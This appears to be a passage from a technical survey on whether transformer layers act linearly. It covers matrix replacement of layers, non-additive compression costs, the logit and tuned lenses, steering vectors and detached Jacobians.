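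Replacing components with matrices gives similar results to deleting them for the first eight components, but the results differ clearly for 12 or more. Mistral-7B provides the cleanest comparison because both methods selected the same components. Deleting the attention in its last 16 layers lowered accuracy by 17.3 points, while replacing it with matrices lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, about a third less.

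Replacing whole layers with matrices reduced accuracy much more than replacing only attention components. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 70.2 to 59.3 when matrices replaced eight whole layers, but only to 69.8 when they replaced eight attention components. Deleting eight whole layers reduced it further, to 40.2. A model can therefore lose substantial accuracy when matrices replace several of its layers, even if its layers have linearity scores close to 1.

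How well the matrices worked also depended on the text used to fit them. Erdogan and colleagues replaced eight attention components of Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. Matrices fitted to Wikipedia text gave 7.18, slightly better than deletion at 7.39, but those fitted to C4 gave 9.57, worse than deletion at 7.48. (The two deletion figures differ because the choice of components also depends on the text.) Mistral-7B showed the same reversal on WikiText-2 and on C4. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on C4, however, the matrices never beat deletion. Perplexity was practically the same with matrices fitted to C4 (11.37 against 11.35) and higher with those fitted to Wikipedia text (12.22 against 11.40).

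### Why a low cost does not prove linearity

Replacing a highly non-linear component with a matrix can do little harm if the model hardly needs the component. Deleting eight attention components of Llama-3.1-8B left accuracy at 69.8, the same as replacing them with matrices. The result is strong evidence of redundancy, but almost none of linearity. Balogh reports no deletion control, so it is unclear how much the quality of the matrices helped keep the performance loss small in GPT-2. Redundancy may be a large part of the explanation, because the middle FFNs of the smallest GPT-2 had R² values as low as 0.22 in Whipp's survey.

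Balogh calls most FFN computations "near-linear" because δ is close to zero for most tokens. But δ measures the effect on the loss, so if an FFN's output barely affects the prediction for some token, δ will be close to zero no matter how poor the linear fit is.

Later layers can also compensate for an error, for example by using attention to bring in the same information from another token. The loss then measures what the whole model can do without the component, and is weak evidence about the component's own computation. Fine-tuning makes this problem worse, because the remaining components can learn to do what the missing one did. In GPT-2 Medium, 200 steps of fine-tuning turned the increase of 17.9% on WikiText-103 into a decrease of 1.0%.

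Finally, an average over ordinary text gives little weight to hard cases. In Balogh's experiments, most tokens lost nothing, but a few lost a lot. The loss also varies between benchmarks. With 16 attention components of Llama-3.1-8B replaced, accuracy on BoolQ stayed at about 82%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question, fell from 65.1% to 39.1%.

A large drop in prediction quality is ambiguous too, since Whipp found that even a matrix with an R² of 0.96 can do serious damage. The most informative test compares the original component, its best matrix and deletion on the same text. The gap between deletion and the matrix measures how much the linear part of the component contributes to the predictions, and the gap between the matrix and the original measures what the rest contributes.

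### Why the costs do not add up

In the experiments on GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of FFNs 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5%. If these increases multiplied, four replacements would raise perplexity by at most about 10% and twelve by at most about 34%. The actual increases before fine-tuning were 17.9% and 246%, although Balogh measured them on different portions of text.

One cause is that each matrix is fitted to the hidden states of the intact model. Once an earlier layer is replaced, the later matrices receive different states, on which they may approximate their layers poorly. Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map that had 34 times fewer parameters, and perplexity rose by only 1.71 points. With five layers replaced, it had risen by 151 points, and the R² of the fits had dropped from 0.94 to 0.60. Salfati attributes the drop to the changed states, but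 part of it may be due to differences in linearity that the layers already had. In the intact model, the last layer scored 0.93 and the 26th only 0.64.

Costs would fail to add up even if the replacements did not affect each other at all. Xu and Yu (2026), in *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?*, measure the cost of a replacement as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new output probabilities. For a small change $\delta_i$ in the scores that the model gives to the possible outputs, this cost is approximately

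$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top F\, \delta_i$$

where the matrix $F$ depends only on the original probabilities. The cost grows with the square of the change. If two replacements shift the scores in exactly the same way, together they cost four times as much as one, or twice the sum of their separate costs. If they shift the scores in opposite ways, the joint cost is zero.

Xu and Yu tested whether the degradation from changing several layers at once equals the sum of the degradations from changing each layer separately. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers, and three image models. Their replacements were mostly smaller FFNs, fewer attention heads or nothing at all, not linear maps. In the language model, the sum was close to the actual degradation as long as they changed only two to six randomly chosen layers, with a median ratio of actual to sum of 1.00. In the image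 models, the actual degradation was usually greater than the sum.

In the language model, the performance losses from separate changes were not additive when the changes affected 17 to 23 layers. Xu and Yu compared a search that minimised the sum of these separate losses with one that also used measured interactions between pairs of changes. To make the layers 40% faster, the additive search removed attention from nine adjacent layers. After fine-tuning, its model had a perplexity of 60.9, compared with 32.5 for the other search's model and 16.9 for the original. *EvoPress* (2024) similarly reports that some compressed language models performed worse than others despite having a lower sum of per-layer errors.

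Removing adjacent layers need not be a bad choice if a single fitted map makes up for all of them. *ReplaceMe* (2025) removes several consecutive layers, fits one matrix to make up for their combined effect, and merges it into the FFN before the gap. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) compared the best choices of layers with and without such a linear repair. At the heaviest level of removal, the repair reduced the share of the damage due to interactions from 57% to 28% in a Llama model and from 62% to 36% in Qwen3-1.7B. Once enough layers were removed, the best choice without repair was two or three separate runs of layers, but with repair it was often a single run, which would have been close to the worst choice without repair.

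Even then, a fitted map can give lower accuracy than deleting the layers. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) fits a separate affine correction at every removed layer, and its average accuracy was higher than *ReplaceMe*'s for every model and removal order compared. But for one removal order in Vicuna-7B, both methods were less accurate than deletion, and the loss was much larger with *ReplaceMe*'s single matrix.

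## Linear maps that skip several layers

A matrix that skips several layers has to approximate their combined effect on a hidden state. It can fit poorly even when each of those layers has a linearity score of 0.99, because the errors from individual layers accumulate and later layers can amplify them.

### How errors grow with distance

Suppose a matrix predicts 99% of the variance of the hidden states from each layer to the next, no matrix can predict the remaining 1% from any earlier state, and later layers carry all directions forward equally. The best matrix across $n$ layers then predicts $0.99^n$ of the variance. That is 72% for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 45% for the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

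Real layers may not meet these assumptions. If one layer applied a non-linear but reversible function and the next layer undid it, a matrix could map the first layer's input to the second layer's output perfectly, even though a matrix fitted to either layer alone would fit badly.

A linear map across many layers can also fail almost completely even when every single step scores high. In the random stack described earlier, each layer adds an independent vector of the same length, so the state after layer 10 contributes only a tenth of the squared length of the state after layer 100. Every step between them has a linearity score above 0.9, but a matrix that skips all 90 layers scores 0.1.

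The score across two layers can also drop when the second layer amplifies what an affine map misses in the first. For example, if the first layer applies the rule $(x, y) \to (x, |y|)$ to the points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the best affine map scores 0.995. A second layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 10 is exactly linear and scores 1, but the best affine map across both layers scores only 0.67, because the part it cannot predict now makes up a third of the variance. If the second layer multiplies by 100 instead, the score across both layers is 0.02.

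Real models depend on directions with little variance. In Salfati's earlier projection experiment, GPT-2's perplexity rose to 3,441 even though the projection kept about 95% of the variance. Salfati also identified the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral 7B that correlate best with the last layer's output. These overlapped by 4% with the 128 directions of greatest variance, close to the 3% (128 out of 4,096) expected of random directions.

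### The logit lens

Interpretability researchers use maps across many layers to turn an intermediate hidden state into words. The model computes its own prediction $p$ from the last hidden state, which is the intermediate state plus all later updates:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_L)), \qquad h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens drops the later updates:

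$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

It needs no training and treats all the remaining layers as the identity.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using a GPT-2 model with 48 layers. The top guesses in early layers ranged from nonsense to plausible kinds of words, and the guesses in later layers gradually converged on the final prediction. When the text ended at "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", and the final prediction was a comma.

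nostalgebraist gave two reasons why this might work. The residual connection makes copying easy, so states tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. The post also describes a model on which the method would fail. If every layer rotated the states before doing anything else, the model could still compute the same predictions, but its intermediate states would make no sense in the last layer's coordinates. A fitted matrix could undo those rotations perfectly. The logit lens is thus the counterpart of the copying score, and it can fail on layers that are exactly linear.

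The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The lens is also biased towards certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities over many tokens differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

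In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that logit lens predictions started to approach the model's final prediction only around the middle of the model, where the updates become smaller. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction. Part of the change could also come from differences in coordinates between layers, since the lens cannot decode information that earlier layers store in a different form.

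### Regression between distant layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, replaced the identity with a least-squares fit. For a layer $\ell$ and any later layer $\ell'$, they chose the matrix

$$A_{\ell',\ell} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \lVert A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

where $s$ runs over the examples. They used a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, fitted the matrices to one random token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, and tested them on 3,000 other sentences. Their R² is an average over coordinates, so a few outlier dimensions cannot dominate it.

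The fitted matrices had higher R² than the identity throughout both models. In BERT, the identity failed completely between most pairs of layers. The published fits probably understate how well a matrix can predict the later hidden states, because the matrices also fit chance patterns in the training data. For GPT-2, with 1,600 coordinates and 9,000 tokens, the approximation given earlier implies that this overfitting raised the held-out error by about a fifth.

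Yom Din and colleagues then mapped intermediate states to the last layer and compared the predictions from these mapped states with the model's own. In early layers of GPT-2, the two top tokens matched in 28 to 45% of cases. Up to layer 44, agreement was more than 20 percentage points higher than when the intermediate states were used unchanged. The map's top token was among the model's ten most likely in 62 to 82% of cases, but that is an easier test, because a common word such as "the" can make the top ten in many contexts. The maps also carried over fairly well to other text. In a 24-layer GPT-2, using maps fitted to Wikipedia on news sentences, and vice versa, reduced top-token agreement by 5.5 to 8%.

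In another experiment, they alternated between ordinary layers and matrices, and scored each combination by multiplying the R² values of its matrices, much like the calculation with $0.99^n$. The combination with the highest product did well when up to half of the layers stayed in place. When more than half stayed, other combinations did better. One reason may be that the product doesn't account for how much later layers amplify each error.

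In Salfati's results for Mistral 7B, the benefit of fitting a readout depends on how many layers it skips. Salfati attached two kinds of readout to intermediate layers. One reused the model's output layer, as the logit lens does. The other had a normalisation and a matrix trained to predict the next token. The table shows how often each readout's top token matched the full model's.

| Layers skipped | Model's own output layer | Trained readout | Gain in points |
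|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5% | 30.2% | 24.7 |
| 8 | 19.6% | 40.4% | 20.8 |
| 4 | 33.7% | 49.4% | 15.7 |

Agreement falls with distance for both, but it falls less for the trained readout. That readout was trained on only about 8,000 tokens, so it was probably well short of the best possible linear readout. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for single attention heads, whose outputs predict each other better when the heads are only a few layers apart.

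Yom Din and colleagues also tested linear approximations of individual components. In the 24-layer GPT-2, they replaced the attention, the FFNs or the normalisation in every layer after $\ell$ with fitted matrices and let the rest of each layer run as usual. Replacing attention harmed the predictions least. From about layer 7, all three replacements gave better predictions than a single matrix mapping layer $\ell$ directly to the last layer.

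Yom Din and colleagues suggest that the result for attention arises because tokens have often gathered the context they need in the early layers. If so, late attention would be dispensable rather than linear. They did not test deletion, but later deletion results from Erdogan and colleagues also suggest redundancy.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues kept the form of the logit lens but put an affine map in front of it:

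$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones, while the model itself stayed fixed. The objective is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over a large body of text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\right]$$

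with $v$ running over the vocabulary. Unlike least squares, this objective penalises an error only if it changes the predicted probabilities. Training started from the identity and took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. It also had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a small increase in loss. The increase was larger when the two layers' hidden states had less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). Apart from two outlier dimensions, this similarity declined smoothly as the layers got farther apart.

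Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. They trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B on the residual stream, attention outputs and FFN outputs. To save memory, they limited each matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction.

In their tests on the smallest GPT-2, cutting the correction in an ordinary tuned lens down to rank 64 left only 59% of its squared size and raised the divergence at the last layer by 54%. But a correction trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens. Very different matrices can thus give almost the same predictions, so a tuned lens's matrix is not a reliable description of the layers it skips.

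Training the tuned lens seems to bring little benefit for image tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher on one combination and lower on the other three.

### Answers that appear too early

A linear map fitted to a hidden state can predict the right answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates $a$, $b$ and $c$, each either 1 or −1, and the later layers compute the product $ab$ and ignore $c$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and take both values equally often, neither correlates with $ab$, so a linear map cannot predict the product from them. But if $c$ equals $ab$ in 95% of the text, a map that predicts $0.9c$ has the right sign 95% of the time and an R² of 0.81. This accuracy is not evidence that the later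 layers act linearly, because they multiply $a$ by $b$, while the map only rescales $c$. Changing $c$ would change the map's prediction but not the model's answer.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same objection to the tuned lens, and tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. On one prompt, which requires getting from Mars to its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. Across six sets of prompts, the tuned lens recovered the intermediate concept less well than either the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, a readout based on averaged derivatives. But it was the best of the three at predicting the model's output at every depth.

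Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signs of what kind of word will follow and outputs the most likely word of that kind. An early "red" could also mean that the model had already found the answer, and the readout alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The evidence is clearer for the first third of the model, where almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the fixed vector $b_\ell$. This vector is the same for every token, so it contains no information about how the later layers treat a particular input.

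*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the tuned lens, which is trained to match a model's final output, to four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe them as guesses that the model later refines, and cite ablations of the lens as support. But because of its training, the lens would also predict common tokens when a state contains little useful information, whether or not the model represents a guess.

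An experiment that does not depend on the lens supports another of their findings. They took a hidden state from a sentiment question and inserted it into Pythia-6.9B while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late layer. The switch came at about the depth where the valid options filled the top ranks in the tuned lens's output, so that output did reflect something about the model's behaviour.

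Intermediate readouts can even be more accurate than the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with known next-token probabilities. The tuned lens's intermediate readouts were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output, even though the lens was trained only to match that output. Perhaps the later layers make a better estimate worse, or perhaps the lens averages out errors it cannot reproduce. Either way, the later layers do something the affine map doesn't capture.

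Researchers have to change the hidden state to find out whether a lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that most affected the tuned lens, then removed each one by setting the hidden states' component along it to its average. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens but not the model. This is good evidence against a misleading cue like $c$ at that layer. It is weaker evidence of linearity, because later layers can depend strongly but very non-linearly on a direction.

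Another test by Belrose and colleagues bears more directly on linearity. They replaced part of a hidden state in Pythia 160M with the corresponding part from another text, then compared how the lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed. The changes were more similar in later layers, where the affine map has fewer layers to skip. Even a clear readout may be a poor guide to where to intervene. In case studies that included toxic text and prompt injections, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the components where a behaviour was most visible were not always the ones where intervening worked best.

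## Linearising a model at a single input

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a hidden state to change the model's output, for example to make the text less toxic. Some researchers justify steering vectors, and readouts such as the logit lens, by the architecture, since a hidden state is a sum of everything the layers have added. Others doubt that the architecture guarantees anything useful, and prefer to measure how a particular model responds to a particular input.

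### What the architecture guarantees

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt asks what happens after someone adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state at layer $q$. If the later updates stayed the same, every later state would move by exactly $v$. But each later layer computes its update from the state it receives, so the updates change too. With $u_k$ as the original updates and $u'_k$ as the new ones, the state after a later layer $\ell$ is

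$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v + \sum_{k=q+1}^{\ell} (u'_k - u_k)$$

The architecture gives no simple rule for the last term. Suppose the state is a single number $h$ and a later layer adds $10 \cdot \max(0, h - 2)$ to it. Adding 1 to the state changes the result by 1 if the state was 0, but by 11 if it was 2. Hewitt attributes the problem mostly to the FFNs and the normalisation, and partly to attention, which also brings in information from other tokens.

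Hewitt adds that the sum has nothing to do with residual connections. In a network without them, each layer's output replaces the previous state, but one can still write the latest state as a weighted sum of all the outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest and 0 for the rest. If such a sum made transformers linear, it would make every neural network linear. Hewitt is right, but residual connections do affect the equation above. They carry $v$ unchanged to every later layer, whereas without them $v$ would have to pass through each layer's non-linear function. How much this helps depends on the size of the last term, which researchers have to measure.

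The evidence for linearity comes from trained models. In *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), the researcher Beren Millidge suggests that neural networks are almost completely linear inside, and lists circumstantial evidence. Moving along straight lines in the internal space of an image generator adds sunglasses or long hair to a face. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from hidden states, and erasing a few directions can often remove a concept. Averaging the weights of different models can also produce a working model.

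Millidge concedes that the whole function cannot be linear, since training would then amount to linear regression. In the comments on the forum version, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, one reader proposed testing a trained network $f$ by comparing $f(x+y)$ with $f(x) + f(y)$. Millidge replied that linearity from input to output is "clearly false" and that the hypothesis concerns the internal features. A network might encode its input non-linearly into a space where adding and scaling features works, then decode the result non-linearly. He guessed that the features are about 90% linear, but called this guess completely uncalibrated. He added that the hypothesis could be wrong because people may notice only the linear features.

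Hewitt concedes in turn that adding vectors can change high-level behaviour to some extent, and suggests that residual connections may help training find functions on which such additions work. He excludes the linear representation hypothesis from his argument and asks only that researchers judge each method by its results, for example by whether steering works better than prompting. The two positions are therefore compatible. Most of Millidge's evidence is about what hidden states contain or adding up weights, not about the maps between layers.

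Steering has mixed results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews a method that uses the average difference between hidden states for examples with and without some behaviour as a steering vector. The method has meaningful effects, but their size varies between behaviours. Large multiples of the vector also make the text less fluent, and the vector has much less effect far from the layer it came from. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested a similar method on Llama 3 8B in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. The method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.6%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 48%.

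### Small changes and the ordinary Jacobian

If the change is small enough, its effect is almost linear whatever the architecture looks like, provided the function is smooth. With $J(x)$ as the Jacobian at the input $x$,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

The error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} L \lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $L$ measures how quickly the Jacobian changes near $x$. Halving $\delta$ cuts this bound to a quarter. The approximation is useful only if it is accurate for changes large enough to matter.

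Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested this on three sizes of GPT-2. They used ten classification tasks, such as detecting toxicity or irony, and found a direction for each task at every layer from average differences between the two classes. They then computed each layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer responds to small changes in the last token's state, and reduced it to a 32-by-32 matrix. They multiplied these matrices to predict how strongly a push at each layer would affect the final state along the task's direction. To check the prediction, they added a tenth of a unit vector to the real model's hidden state, subtracted it in a second run, and compared the results.

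The average correlation between the predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.68 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.74 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.997 in GPT-2 Large. Nettasinghe and Joseph also used the predictions to steer GPT-2 Large by spreading a push over several layers. Equal pushes at every layer often needed two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared pushes) for the same effect.

This is good evidence that small changes have predictable effects in GPT-2 Large, but the test can miss two kinds of error. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that were all double the true effects would still get a perfect score. And taking the difference between the responses to a push and its opposite cancels any part of the response that is the same for both, including the whole quadratic term. Three models from one family are also too few to establish that larger models are generally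 more predictable. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their matrices as deliberately local, since they compute them around particular prompts.

A Jacobian computed for one prompt would be more useful if it also worked for others. Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared the strongest output directions of every pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, where an affine layer would score 1, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept.

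Their score can be high for two very different matrices because it ignores the input directions. Suppose one Jacobian copies the first input coordinate to the first output coordinate, and another copies the second input coordinate there. The two respond to entirely different changes in the input, but their similarity score is 1.

Steering provides a more practical test. Skifstad and colleagues computed one set of Jacobians around an average state and used it for all prompts, to choose pushes that account for how later layers respond. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced toxic continuations to 0.12%, against 0.66% for a controller that had the same target but did not use Jacobians. MMLU accuracy did not fall. The advantage was much smaller in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.22% against 0.28%). The researchers tuned each method separately, so tuning may explain some of the difference.

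### From small changes to whole outputs

The Jacobian describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and multiplying it by the input generally doesn't give the output. RMSNorm is an extreme case. It maps (3, 4) to about (0.85, 1.13), and scaling (3, 4) by any positive number doesn't change that result. A small change along the direction of (3, 4) therefore has no effect, so multiplying the Jacobian at (3, 4) by (3, 4) gives zero.

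For some simpler networks, the product does equal the output. Arcadia Science (2025), a research organisation, describes networks that contain only matrices and the ReLU function, with no added constants. For any given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or replaces it with zero, so the network acts as a single matrix, which is the Jacobian. This matrix stays the same until the input changes enough to switch a ReLU on or off, so the network is piecewise linear, like the rule $(x, |y|)$ in the first section.

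A transformer does not have this property, so Golden uses the detached Jacobian instead. Many open models have no added constants in their layers, and every remaining operation can be written as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input:

$$f(x) = A(x)\,x$$

Golden runs the model on a prompt $x^*$, keeps $A(x^*)$ fixed, and takes the derivative of $A(x^*)\,x$. The name comes from the command in the software library PyTorch for treating a quantity as a constant when taking derivatives. Freezing $A(x^*)$ does not change the model's output for the prompt. Freezing works as follows for the three kinds of non-linear operation.

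- **Normalisation:** Golden fixes the divisor. For the input (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, so RMSNorm becomes multiplication by 1/3.54, or about 0.283. This gives (0.85, 1.13), as it should.
- **Attention:** Golden fixes the weights $a_{ij}$, which leaves a weighted sum of the states, each multiplied by the fixed matrix $W_{OV}$.
- **Gates:** In Llama's FFN, which multiplies two branches together, Golden fixes the branch with the Swish function and lets the other vary. If an activation function stands alone, he writes it as the input times a factor, such as $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ for Swish, and fixes the factor.

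### A gated unit in numbers

Suppose a unit with two inputs computes $\mathrm{Swish}(x_1) \cdot x_2$. For the input (2, 3), the Swish branch is about 1.762 and the output is 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.28. Golden's method fixes the 1.762, which makes the unit a matrix with the single row (0, 1.762). One could equally well fix $x_2$ at 3 and the sigmoid inside Swish at 0.881. The unit then becomes 0.881 × 3 × $x_1$, with the row (2.642, 0).

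The table compares these two matrices and the ordinary Jacobian with the unit itself.

| | Row | Matrix times (2, 3) | Change if $x_1$ rises by 0.1 | Change if $x_2$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit itself | – | 5.28 | 0.328 | 0.176 |
| Ordinary Jacobian | (3.272, 1.762) | 11.83 | 0.327 | 0.176 |
| Swish branch fixed | (0, 1.762) | 5.28 | 0 | 0.176 |
| Other branch and sigmoid fixed | (2.642, 0) | 5.28 | 0.264 | 0 |

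Both frozen matrices reproduce the output exactly, although one uses only the second input and the other uses only the first. Neither correctly predicts how the output changes when both inputs can change. The ordinary Jacobian predicts small changes almost exactly, but multiplying it by the input gives more than twice the true output.

The ordinary Jacobian is still valid as a local approximation despite this failure. The approximation $f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$ starts from the true output, so it is exact when the change $\delta$ is zero. An affine map matches the true output at $x$ by adding a constant, which for this unit would be 5.28 − 11.83 = −6.55. Golden's matrices have no added constant, so the whole output can be divided among the input tokens.

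### What Golden found

For a prompt with several tokens, there is one matrix per token, and the output vector $y$ is the sum of their products with the embeddings:

$$y = \sum_i J^+_i\, x_i$$

Golden computed these matrices for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models. The largest was Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The relative error of one in a million mentioned earlier is for 32-bit arithmetic, and in 16-bit arithmetic it was about one in a thousand. A revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if it were only rounding error. For Llama 3.2 3B and a prompt of eight tokens, the computation took about ten seconds on a graphics processor.

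Golden then measured how many directions each matrix uses. With $s_1, s_2, \dots$ as the strengths from the singular value decomposition, the stable rank is

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots}{s_{\max}^2}$$

This measure is 1 if only one direction has any strength and equals the number of directions if all are equally strong. Its average for the first token over 100 short phrases was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces.

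Golden interpreted the strongest directions by converting them to words. He compared input directions with the embeddings of all tokens and passed output directions through the unembedding matrix. For the bridge prompt, the output directions gave candidate next words. The input directions gave words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some words with no clear relation to it.

He also computed matrices from the embeddings to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only" as the next word, the early layers gave nothing intelligible. From about layer 25 of 40, the strongest directions gave words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" became prominent in later layers. Structural terms ("span", "deck") and geographical ones ("coast", "beach") also appeared near the end, but other directions gave "Saddam", "Kuwait" and "Memphis".

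### Why an exact match is weak evidence

For any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix

$$A = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

turns $x$ into $y$ exactly. If the input is (3, 4) and the output is (10, 0), the matrix has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 0), and indeed 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. This works for every function, even one that looks up a random output for each input. An exact match at a single input is therefore no evidence that a function is linear. It does confirm that Golden froze the right quantities and that his software works.

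There are also infinitely many such matrices, because adding any matrix that maps $x$ to zero gives another. Golden builds his from the model's own weights and activations, unlike the simple formula, but the result still depends on what he freezes, as the gated unit shows. Because he fixes the attention weights, his matrices leave out how the input determines which tokens the model attends to. If a word's only role were to direct attention to another word, its contribution in these matrices would be zero, even if changing it would change the prediction completely.

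The matrices also work only at the exact input they were computed for, so Golden changed his description of the models from "locally" linear in the first version of the paper to "pointwise" linear in the revised one. He argues that this limitation matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens, never values in between. But people who want to explain a prediction usually also want to know how changing a word in the prompt would have affected it, and that requires a new set of matrices.

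### What the structure shows

The matrices could still be informative if their directions described how the model reached its prediction. The low stable rank is only limited evidence of this, because a matrix can have a low stable rank and still have many weaker directions. One with a single direction of strength 100 and 600 directions of strength 1 has a stable rank of 1.06, the same as the average for Llama's first token. The weaker directions could matter if the input lay mostly along them. One could test this by removing all but the strongest few directions and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

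Golden also found that the stable rank of the combined matrix falls as more layers are included, but this often happens when many matrices are multiplied together. For example, a matrix with strengths 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.25, but applying it ten times gives strengths of 1,024 and 1 and a stable rank of almost exactly 1.

It is also unsurprising that the strongest output direction gives likely next words. If one direction dominates a token's matrix, the product $J^+_i x_i$ will usually point along it. If that token also contributes most of the output $y$, then $y$ points the same way. The model predicts the next word from $y$, so in that case the direction must give the predicted words, however the model arrived at them.

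The words from intermediate layers are more interesting, because no such argument applies to them directly. But they depend on the same assumption as the logit lens, that intermediate states use the same coordinates as the last layer. Words from early layers may be unintelligible simply because those layers use different coordinates. Golden's comparison of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 is also tentative. He suggests that Llama's secondary directions are more abstract. For the phrase "The broken", for example, the words for Llama's directions included "promises", while those for Qwen's included "window" and "vase". Only 14 of the 100 phrases showed this contrast strongly.

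### Testing the matrices by intervention

Golden made a first attempt at changing a model's behaviour with these matrices. He computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result with the new prompt's own state at that layer:

$$\lambda\, h(x_{\text{new}}) + (1 - \lambda)\, J^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}$$

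Given the prompt "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the bridge in a sentence about a hike in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B described it as a Broadway show.

Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic representations. These three examples suggest that the matrices contain information about the bridge, but an ordinary steering vector might have had the same effect. If one output direction dominates the matrix, its product with almost any prompt is a multiple of the same vector, so the method comes close to adding a fixed vector. A fair test would compare the method with adding that direction alone, or with adding the hidden state for "The Golden Gate".

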